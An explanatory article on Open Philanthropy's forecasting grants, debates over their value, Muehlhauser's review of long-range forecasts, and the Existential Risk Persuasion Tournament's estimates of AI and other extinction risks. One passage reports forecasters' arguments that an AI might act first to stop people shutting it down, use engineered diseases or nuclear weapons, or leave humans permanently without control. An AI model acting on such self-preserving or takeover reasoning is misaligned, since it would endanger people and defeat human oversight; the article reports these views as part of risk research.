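# Open Philanthropy's forecasting program and the use of forecasts to prioritize AI risk

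## What Open Philanthropy funded in forecasting, and why the fund's value was disputed

Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. From 2019 onward, it funded websites, contests and research in which people estimated the probabilities of future events. Many of these forecasts were about how fast artificial intelligence would improve and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Coefficient Giving also spends heavily on reducing that risk, and it funds work on pandemics, malaria and farm animals, so the forecasts could in principle change how it divides its budget. It closed its forecasting fund in March 2026.

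Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched Open Philanthropy in 2011. Their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that the new name, Coefficient Giving, marks its opening to other donors. Chief executive Alexander Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it gave over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

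Open Philanthropy divided its work into two portfolios. Global Health and Wellbeing covered global health, economic growth and farm animal welfare. Global Catastrophic Risks covered AI, biosecurity and, for administrative purposes, forecasting.

The forecasting discussed here is judgmental, meaning that people reason their way to a probability because no statistical model can settle the question. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI forecasting tools that closed in February 2026, contrasts this with weather forecasting and financial trading, which draw on large sets of structured data. There is no such data for nuclear war. In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions, and the organizers score or reward them for accuracy. Open Philanthropy describes "superforecasters" as people with a strong track record of making accurate predictions. They mostly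 earned those records on short-term geopolitical questions. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research established the field, popularized the term.

Two ideas about accuracy recur. A forecaster has good calibration if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is cheap, though: in a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and tells nobody anything. The Brier score also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. For N questions, with *f* the stated probability and *o* the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), it is

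Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters worsen their expected score if they misstate the probability. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Nobody can calculate a forecast's score until the outcome is known, which makes the score hard to use for questions about the year 2100.

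### The grants

Open Philanthropy's early forecasting funding was small and came through people working on AI. In July 2019 it gave a $100,000 contract to Metaculus, a website where members of the public enter forecasts and build up a record, for work on the future of machine learning. Carl Shulman, an outside adviser, recommended the contract, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament*. It produced 111 questions with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 of them had resolved by June 2023 (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the AI governance team and had written a report on long-range forecasts in 2019, investigated a companion contract of $121,124 with the forecasting company Hypermind. That contract was for forecasts on hardware, benchmarks, research trends and economic impact.

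Much larger sums followed.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Metaculus | $100,000 | Forecasts on machine learning |
| September 2021 | ARLIS, University of Maryland | $7,993,780 | Two forecasting platforms for policymakers' questions |
| October 2021 | University of Pennsylvania (Tetlock) | $275,000 | Planning a forecasting tournament |
| May 2022 | Metaculus | $5,500,000 | Platform and services |
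| December 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute | $6,305,675 | Science of forecasting |
| April 2023 | Metaculus | $3,000,000 | Platform |
| April 2024 | Metaculus | $2,750,000 | Platform |
| May 2024 | Sage | $550,000 | Forecasting software |
| February 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute | $10,080,000 | Science of forecasting and its use in policy |

Most of these dates and amounts are in Good Ventures' list of forecasting awards. The 2022 and 2023 Metaculus awards have their own pages, Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* and *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)*. The nine awards total about $36.6 million, and all but $825,000 went to Metaculus, ARLIS and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded. Besides these nine awards, Open Philanthropy gave FRI a $75,000 prize for its write-up of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022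 contest on threats to humanity. It also lists $532,400 to Metaculus for tournaments, filed under AI risk.

Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for these grants were fairly consistent. In 2022 it hoped a better Metaculus would help it and its grantees plan against extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. Its *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* gives much the same reason, adding that the site had a strong track record and sold forecasting services directly to organizations. Open Philanthropy said FRI's first large award would pay for a new platform and for tests of different forecasting techniques. For the second, Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists work on the methodological problems of forecasting existential risks, on estimating those risks, and on early warning signals. Open Philanthropy described Sage's funding as support for tools such as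 Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions, which individuals use to record and practice their own predictions. Over these years the Metaculus awards shrank while FRI's grew, so by 2025 the largest single grant was for research instead of a platform.

Open Philanthropy had no separate forecasting program until 2024. Muehlhauser's team made the forecasting grants alongside its work on AI governance. Benjamin Tereick, who had studied forecasts of existential risk at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, joined in August 2023 to take over the work, and Javier Prieto moved over from Muehlhauser's team. In *New Grantmaking Program*, Tereick (2024) announced on 19 February that forecasting was an official focus area with a staff of two. The program aimed to get more decision-makers to adopt forecasting and to supply accurate forecasts on questions that could plausibly change their decisions. Tereick said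 the team did not yet know which type of project was most promising. The team later relabeled older grants as forecasting grants, so the public database makes the program look older than it is.

### The closure

The program's last open call, launched in late 2025, offered $8–10 million in total for AI tools. Applicants could propose AI systems that make forecasts, or systems for "sound reasoning" more broadly, such as fact-checkers and tests of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Coefficient Giving expected to give a typical project between $100,000 and $1 million over six months to two years. Proposals were due on 6 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving added a notice to the page saying that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund, would still evaluate the proposals, and expected to fund fewer of them than it had announced. It has listed the fund as inactive since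 30 March, though it continues to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

It has published no reason for the closure. Neither notice gives one, and Berger's annual letter, which appeared on 12 March, between the two dates, does not mention the fund. The forecaster Nuño Sempere discussed the closure in his newsletter *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (Sempere, 2026), but put that part behind a paywall, after remarking that he felt freer to speak because a grant connected with the newsletter would not be renewed. A shortage of money seems a poor explanation, since Berger reported in the letter that total giving rose by more than half in 2025 and that nearly every fund had a higher budget for 2026.

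Nothing public confirms that the rise of AI forecasters made the fund seem unnecessary, and the timing is ambiguous. However, the call described AI systems as close to the level of pooled forecasts by non-expert humans, and predicted that they would soon match or beat top superforecasters, which would make forecasting far cheaper and quicker.

This was a fairly bold claim when the call opened. In the regular contests on Metaculus between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI bots, the professionals had won by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. The gap was down to 1.25 points by spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 for the summer season, far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). This result doesn't show that the teams were equally good, and individual humans still had an edge. Professionals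 took the top four places on the combined leaderboard and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecaster median on questions taken from prediction platforms. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate from them to make the comparison.

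So the expectation in the call has held up well, at least for questions that resolve within weeks or months. But the call was also for relevant forecasts, and a machine's accuracy may not help much with that. In the call's own example, a candidate's chances of winning an election can move from 45% to 60% without giving most people a reason to act differently. Forecasts of what would happen if a government took some step, such as emissions under a given carbon tax, are more useful for deciding what to do.

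### The dispute over value

People had been arguing about relevance since the launch. Tereick's *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (2024) is the copy of the announcement posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The first commenters there were mostly doubtful. One suspected that forecasting appealed to effective altruists because they like games. Another asked who read the reports of INFER, the platform that came out of the ARLIS grant, and whether its staff had regular contact with senior officials. A third argued that companies would be paying for the forecasts if they were so valuable.

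In his reply on 29 February 2024, Tereick conceded that judgmental forecasting had been less successful than one might have expected ten years earlier. He said his team would ask applicants "why isn't this an industry?" more often than other grantmakers do. But he argued that better information should improve decisions, that many things other than uselessness could explain slow adoption, and that everyone may be waiting for someone else to pay for working out how to forecast well. He cited the XPT as a success because it had changed some people's beliefs and, through them, some career and funding decisions. He added that forecasting had received only about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending, a level that did not require the field to become a multi-billion-dollar industry.

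The 1% figure seems roughly right even for later years. A forum commenter put the Forecasting Fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million, which is at most 1.6% of the more than $1 billion the funder directed that year. But the fund's small share is a weaker defense than it appears. Berger's letter describes the funder's traditional method as equalizing marginal returns, so that an extra dollar does about as much good in one fund as in any other. By that standard, even a small fund has to do at least as much good per dollar as the alternatives.

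Eli Lifland pressed this point in the same thread on 8 March. He belonged to the forecasting group Samotsvety and was affiliated with Sage, which received its grant two months later. He thought most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants had much lower expected value than its AI safety grants, and that the visible impact per dollar of Metaculus and INFER had been underwhelming. He also thought effective altruists overrate forecasting and the rest of the world underrates it.

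Lifland's argument depended partly on what superforecasters are good at. A grantmaker choosing whether to fund an organization is also forecasting, and hardly anyone would expect a superforecaster to do this better. Chess is a more extreme example, since chess players predict the best move better than generalists do. Lifland did not know where long-term questions about AI fall between geopolitics and chess. He also guessed, very roughly, that 30–60% of people working full-time on AI safety could become superforecasters if they put in the time, which would make the title less impressive.

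Lifland said the next day that he was not arguing for abolition. He also added a note that, based on a comment by Tereick, the program's scope differed from what he had assumed. He was most interested in AI products for forecasting, which the program's final call sought to fund. Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting tools, agreed with much of the criticism but compared forecasting to accounting, which seldom produces one large, visible decision but still helps an organization manage itself better. This is a reasonable description of how forecasts might help, but a benefit of this kind is very hard to check.

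Marcus Abramovitch is more skeptical of benefits that can't be seen. He was once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market (a site where people trade on whether events will happen, so that the price works as a probability). After the fund closed, he published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (Abramovitch, 2026), which he had kept in draft for three years. He estimates that funders linked to effective altruism have put nearly $100 million into forecasting, and argues that this is enough to expect results like those of other causes, such as hens out of cages or malaria deaths averted. In his view, a funder who makes risky bets in the hope of a few large wins has to stop when the wins don't come. He also doubts that people really needed the answers, because they would then have paid teams to forecast important questions, and most of the funding went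 to platforms and tools instead.

Abramovitch gives no breakdown of the $100 million. He listed the Swift Centre as receiving millions, but one of its forecasters replied that it had received no such sum and earned most of its income from clients. Abramovitch accepted the correction. His observation about platforms still holds. Metaculus and ARLIS account for more than half of the money in the table above, and even the Swift Centre forecaster agreed that the field had received too much money and that most of it was misallocated to platforms and research.

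Others thought Abramovitch's criticism was too broad. A researcher who runs social-science experiments wrote that they would no longer design one without first collecting forecasts to help decide how large the study must be. Abramovitch had suggested simply asking three smart people. The researcher answered that averaging even five forecasts captures much of the benefit of a crowd, that averaging had cut squared error by about 60% in their own data, and that we know this because someone funded research on forecasting.

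Josh Rosenberg, who heads FRI, wrote the longest comment on Abramovitch's post. He has a stake, which he declared, because his institute received more of this money than anyone else. He uses two kinds of evidence to argue for past impact, and they deserve different weight.

Anyone can check the first kind. The International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and reports from the think tank RAND cite FRI's work, as do *The New York Times* and *The Economist*. Rosenberg also says the XPT helped prompt the funder's call for proposals on better AI benchmarks, and the funder's public write-up cites the tournament. Citations show that people read the research, but not that anyone acted differently because of it. The benchmark call is the clearest case of an actual decision, and the organization that made it was also paying for the forecasts.

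The more significant claims of influence rest on confidential details. Rosenberg says FRI has informed frontier AI companies' policies on what safeguards they need as their models become more capable, advised senior US national security officials, and informed research at American and British government agencies, but he says he cannot share many of the details. The Swift Centre's representative made similar claims about AI companies and a British minister's team, with similar limits on what could be shared. These claims may well be true. Companies and security officials rarely publish who advised them, so their silence is not proof of failure. But an outsider cannot tell from these claims whether a forecast changed a decision. Coefficient Giving was presumably better placed to ask. It closed the fund and kept some of the grants, which is consistent with a mixed verdict but does not prove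 that it reached one.

Rosenberg wrote that the impact of forecasting research has been "far from the dream I've long had for it", and that he is uncertain whether it will do enough in future. He would compare FRI with think tanks and public data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also diffuse, rather than with malaria nets. He expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. He thinks prediction markets work badly for the questions officials most need answered, such as how far a particular safeguard would reduce a risk, so he thinks someone has to pay experts to answer them.

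Much of the disagreement is about what counts as forecasting. Several defenders pointed to estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, including the scenario *AI 2027*. Oliver Habryka had guessed in the 2024 thread that work on AI timelines had moved more altruistic money in recent years than any other research. If that work counts, it is hard to say forecasting has changed nothing. But much of it came from small teams writing long reports, and Lifland had explicitly excluded such work from his criticism. Its influence is therefore weak evidence for funding platforms and tournaments.

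One commenter welcomed the closure because forecasting grants will now presumably have to meet the same criteria as everything else in whichever fund pays for them. In the AI fund, they would compete directly with AI safety grants, and Lifland thought most of them compared unfavorably with those.

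## What Muehlhauser's 2019 report found about long-range forecasts

Many of the events that worry Coefficient Giving are decades away, and most evidence about forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within months. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (October 2019), Muehlhauser asked how accurate forecasts tend to be when they look ten or more years ahead, and how much to rely on them. His main finding was that very little can be learned about either question from past forecasting exercises. A large set of clear forecasts that turned out wrong would have been evidence that long-range forecasting fails, but nobody could fairly score most of the forecasts he had.

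Muehlhauser looked at past forecasts because the ideal study, which would test many methods on many questions, would take at least ten years to produce results. Most arguments he had seen about long-range forecasting were anecdotal, with optimists listing prescient forecasts and pessimists listing embarrassing ones. He searched for studies that systematically checked large collections of old forecasts and found a few, all with serious limitations. He also gathered old forecasts to score, but decided that the results would probably not justify the effort. Finally, he commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts from the researchers who had done one of the more transparent studies. They registered their plan in advance but later changed some of the source documents.

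For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Carie Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, and her colleagues extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. They judged 761 clear enough to assess and could check 435. Of those, 152 (35%) counted as successes.

The success rate was about the same for forecasts of ten years (34%), 11 to 20 years (33%) and more than 20 years (36%). A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could miss by up to three years and a 30-year forecast by up to nine. The similar success rates therefore don't show that longer forecasts were as accurate as shorter ones.

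Mullins also concluded that every forecasting method beat an uninformed guess, which she calculated would succeed 21% of the time. The statistical test doesn't support this, because it only checked whether a method was significantly worse than guessing. Forecasts based on expert opinion passed the test even though they succeeded 17% of the time. Muehlhauser found the guessing baseline unconvincing and advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

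### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser listed seven obstacles, the most basic of which is vague wording. Anyone with the data can check a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would be 380 parts per million by 2000. A 1964 forecast was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asked whether a machine that only did well on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. Another 1964 forecast was that there would be "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000. Vaccines against individual diseases had been available since the early 1900s, so Mullins's researchers assumed they were misreading the forecast.

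Even a precise forecast can't be checked if nobody collected the right data. In 1967, forecasters expected the United States to have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. Mullins found two sources for the actual figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted people aged 15 and older. Other forecasts were about Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer existed when the forecasts came due.

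Old forecasts also rarely come with probabilities, so a list of hits and misses can't show whether a forecaster was well calibrated or badly overconfident. Suppose that half of someone's predictions come true. If they stated 50% confidence each time, their Brier score is 0.25. If they stated 90%, they score 0.01 on each success and 0.81 on each failure, for an average of 0.41.

Muehlhauser had met this problem in an earlier review, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), which looked at a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. The book lists 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. A panel of eight experts assembled by another researcher later judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The panel rated "pervasive business use of computers" among the best forecasts and human hibernation among the worst.

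Kahn and Wiener gave no probability for each item, but wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser considered the more charitable reading that they only thought most of the items had a good chance of happening. He rejected it because the book has a second list of "less likely" innovations, at roughly even odds "give or take a factor of five". This implies probabilities of up to 83% for the second list, so those for the first list must have been higher. On this reading, Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. The inference is reasonable, but it would have been unnecessary if they had given a probability for each item.

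Even when forecasts include probabilities, a score means little without a baseline, because a forecaster can score well with easy predictions, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. Nobody in 1967 polled other experts on the same 100 innovations, so we can't tell which ones would have seemed obvious at the time.

It is also unclear how hard the old forecasters were trying to be accurate. Many exercises had no concrete plan for checking the results, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the original teams nor their funders checked the forecasts from even the most prominent exercises. Few exercises had competing forecasters answer the same questions, and some used scoring rules that did not reward people for stating their true beliefs.

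The sixth obstacle is that few studies randomly assigned people to methods, which makes it hard to tell why some forecasts did better than others. In Mullins's data, forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and those from expert opinion 16% (before she removed outliers). But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by the think tank RAND, the same report that predicted general immunization. The gap could reflect that report's subjects or wording as much as its method.

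The last obstacle is that past forecasting exercises may not resemble a grantmaker's own forecasting. Muehlhauser discussed this using Tetlock's work, which avoids most of the other problems.

### Tetlock's two projects

Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, a tournament for the US intelligence research agency IARPA, looked only one to six months ahead, so they provide little direct evidence about forecasting a decade out. Muehlhauser found one suggestive result in an unpublished report from the project. About a year before questions closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance at picking the right side of 50%, while superforecasters did substantially better. The superforecasters were also about as accurate a year out as four months out.

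He thought this was compatible with their accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, but said we can't know. The shape of such a curve also depends on the questions. A question about whether an earthquake will happen by December gets easier as December approaches simply because most of the period has already passed.

Tetlock's older project, Expert Political Judgment, collected forecasts for one to 25 years ahead. When he published the main results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so the "long-term" results in his book are mostly for three to five years. Tetlock later wrote that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and people sometimes cite this as evidence that long-range forecasting is hopeless. Muehlhauser checked the scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected from that description.

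The missing results arrived in March 2023, and Muehlhauser updated his report with a link to them. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the analysis, and the authors write that it might not exist without Muehlhauser's prodding. The forecasters estimated how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also estimated how likely borders were to change through secession, war or negotiation.

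| Topic and horizon | Always predict no change | Always predict the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

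These are Brier scores, so lower is better. The base rate here is how often the event actually happened over the period, which nobody could have known in advance, so beating it is an achievement. Both groups beat it on both topics over 10 and 25 years. Experts had a clear advantage on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where error also grew about two and a half times as fast.

In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues largely accept that the difference arises because specialists can learn to recognize the technology and motives a country needs to build a bomb, while borders change for many local reasons. Over 25 years, the experts on average gave Pakistan, North Korea and India chances of 71–75%, while non-experts gave them 51–54%. The experts gave Japan 5%, but they also gave Iran 52%, and Iran did not declare itself a nuclear power.

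This is the best evidence so far that people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it is limited. Only those three countries changed status. The 1988 group had four nuclear experts and the 1997 group had 11, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and they warn against sweeping conclusions from a narrow slice of history. The study overcomes several of the obstacles Muehlhauser identified because it has clear questions, probabilities and baselines. But it covers only two topics, and he was looking for a large and varied collection of forecasts.

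The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, which is closer to the catastrophes that Open Philanthropy worries about. Experts gave it a 5% chance within ten years, and non-experts gave it 13%. There was no war, so the experts scored better. If there had been one in that decade, they would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. With only one outcome to score, nobody can tell whether the experts judged the risk better or the world was lucky. For the century to 2097, the two groups barely differed, at 40% and 42%.

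### Grantmakers' own forecasts

Muehlhauser doubted that the findings of even good studies of this kind would apply to grantmaking. Tetlock's team had written its questions carefully, with fixed answer options and indisputable outcomes, whereas Open Philanthropy's staff wrote theirs quickly while filling out a form about a grant. The factors that mattered most to a grant were often impossible to define precisely or would have taken too much work to define, and staff rarely had a clear base rate to start from. These differences suggested that their forecasts would be less accurate than the ones Tetlock had studied.

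Other differences favored the staff. Many had done several hours of calibration training, and they knew what Tetlock's research had shown. Some grants depended on stable long-run trends continuing, which may be easier to predict than elections, but others depended on events that had never happened. Muehlhauser could not say whether the differences favored the staff overall, so he proposed that they keep making long-range forecasts and eventually check them.

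*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reported the first substantial results. By March 2022 staff had recorded 2,850 predictions, such as whether a grantee would hire staff in two more countries by a certain date. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had marked 743 as true or false. The predictions were reasonably well calibrated, except that events with a stated chance above 90% happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight such predictions. In later comments, Prieto tested for overconfidence across the whole range and found some evidence of it, mostly weak.

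The overall Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and is about 0.25 here because about half of them did. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates events that will happen from those that won't, and could range from 0 to 0.25 here. Prieto reports a resolution of 0.037, which leaves only about 0.004 for miscalibration. So staff were well calibrated, but they were not much better than chance at telling which events would happen. Muehlhauser explained that people can learn calibration through training and reflection, whereas resolution requires research on each question, and staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

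Longer-range forecasts were about as accurate as shorter-range ones, but these results provide almost no evidence about long-range forecasting in Muehlhauser's sense. About half of the predictions covered two years or less, and only 13% covered four years or more. Prieto suggested that staff may have attempted distant forecasts only when the question seemed easy. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and the 743 predictions were not a random sample.

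Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* page says staff began recording forecasts in early 2016, so no ten-year forecast could come due before 2026. In April 2025 the page still linked to Prieto's 2022 review as its account of how accurate staff forecasts had been.

### Objections

One objection is that Muehlhauser's question was too broad to have an answer. The Sun will almost certainly exist in ten years, and nobody can predict a coin flip that far ahead, so the average accuracy of long-range forecasts depends on which questions someone chose to ask. The 2023 results support this, since the same people forecast nuclear proliferation much better than border changes. A funder only needs to know how accurate forecasts are on the kinds of questions it faces, and it could learn this by sorting questions into types and measuring accuracy on each. Muehlhauser's concern about relevance already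 partly reflects this view.

Holden Karnofsky was more optimistic in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine* (2022). Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common reply, which he attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen, is to ask how well past thinkers predicted the future. So he and his collaborators scored nonfiction predictions by mid-20th-century science fiction writers, including Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein. The writers' record was neither great nor terrible, and he concluded that futurism may work fine. He also thought that recent work on AI was more careful than the writers' predictions, with surveys of hundreds of researchers and reports that took thousands of hours.

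Dan Luu, a blogger, took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and assessed those whose predictions were old enough to check. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he found their record quite bad and took this as evidence against current efforts to predict the distant future.

In *Charitable reads of anti AGI x risk arguments part 1*, a critic of Karnofsky's evidence argues that vague predictions make the record look better than it is. The critic compares such predictions to saying today that AI will have important economic consequences. Asimov's more specific predictions for 2020 or earlier included settlements on the moon and practical fusion power. Scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe are also specific, so on this view they are more like Asimov's prediction of moon settlements.

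This is a fair criticism of Karnofsky's conclusion, but neither his evidence nor Luu's can settle the matter. Getting 40% of predictions right would be a poor record for a writer who was nearly certain of them all, but an impressive one if everyone else had thought them very unlikely.

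## What forecasting tournaments found about AI risk, and how accurate they have been

The XPT asked superforecasters, who have good records on short-term questions, and experts in the main threats to forecast human extinction. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The organizers recruited the experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, research labs and groups that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts were not a representative sample of their professions.

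Open Philanthropy gave Tetlock's university a planning grant in 2021 but did not fund the tournament itself. Afterwards, it awarded a prize for the write-up and made grants to the institute.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons, then joined teams to discuss them. Each team summarized the strongest argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower numbers, and the main disagreements. Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The organizers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good written reasons because they wanted participants to improve each other's forecasts.

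Ordinary scoring can't reward forecasts about 2100, because most of the forecasters will be dead by then, and if humanity has gone extinct, no one will be alive to pay them. For questions about years after 2030, the XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the most accurate predictions of the others earned the highest scores. This is meant to encourage careful reasoning, since someone who expects the others to reason carefully should predict them best by doing the same.

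Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate on short-range questions. Nobody knows whether this holds for questions about 2100. If it does, it favors lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) gave AI a 0.088% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts (only five people) gave it 0.24%, both far below the medians for their groups. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other, so their scores may partly reflect familiarity with each other's views.

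### The estimates for 2100

In the XPT, extinction includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, and a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of people within five years. The table gives the median probability of each by 2100.

| Cause | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
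| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

The experts in each of the first three rows are specialists in that row's subject. About 30 AI experts answered, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* lists 13 nuclear experts. Only seven biorisk experts gave the figures for engineered pathogens. The organizers worried that discussing how to cause such a disaster might spread dangerous ideas, so they moved the question from the main tournament to a separate survey, where respondents gave no written reasons. The hundredfold gap between the groups on engineered pathogens therefore deserves much less weight than the eightfold gap on AI.

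Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. AI experts gave higher estimates than the other specialists for both outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from a more general one about how fragile the world is.

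People's estimates of probabilities this small are also rather unstable. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes is about twice the sum of their medians for each cause in the tournament. This is not necessarily a mistake, because medians don't have to add up and the list of causes was incomplete. More worryingly, when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages in a parallel survey of the public, the estimated chance of extinction was roughly a million times lower. A member of the institute's staff thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, because they are more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject, but the XPT did not test this.

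Forecasters with low estimates of AI risk argued that killing nearly everyone would be hard because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would have little reason to hunt them down, and the rest of humanity would fight back. They also pointed to the poor record of past predictions about advanced AI. Forecasters with high estimates replied that an AI would have many possible methods, including engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, and might only need to succeed once. It might also have a reason to act first, to stop people from shutting it down. The argument about remote populations is much stronger against extinction than against catastrophe, and it doesn't rule out people surviving but permanently losing control to AI, an outcome the XPT did not ask about.

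### Why discussion changed few minds

Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds, even among the most active. Some participants blamed the format in comments under the institute's announcement. One lost motivation because everything took longer than expected, with a single forecast about pandemics taking about 90 minutes. Replies from the team, a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, often took more than a week, by which time this participant had forgotten the details. Another wanted to set up calls and doubted that people could discuss such complicated subjects well in slow comment threads. A third found the tournament tedious at times but kept going, partly out of commitment and partly for the money. According to another commenter, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out.

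Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another possible reason, which is that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views. If they had weighed the evidence methodically, four months of argument should have brought them closer. They may have done this more on distant questions because they were unlikely to be embarrassed by the answer. In support, the researchers report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

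The second observation is stronger evidence than the first. Someone who thinks the danger will come from AI systems far more capable than those of 2022 has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024. So the pattern fits sincere concern about later systems as well as it fits biased reasoning.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

If weak effort were the main problem, people who worked harder and only on AI should have come closer to agreeing. The institute tested this in April and May 2023, with funding from Open Philanthropy. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 AI skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, partly on video calls. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by Open Philanthropy staff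 and other people in effective altruism. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

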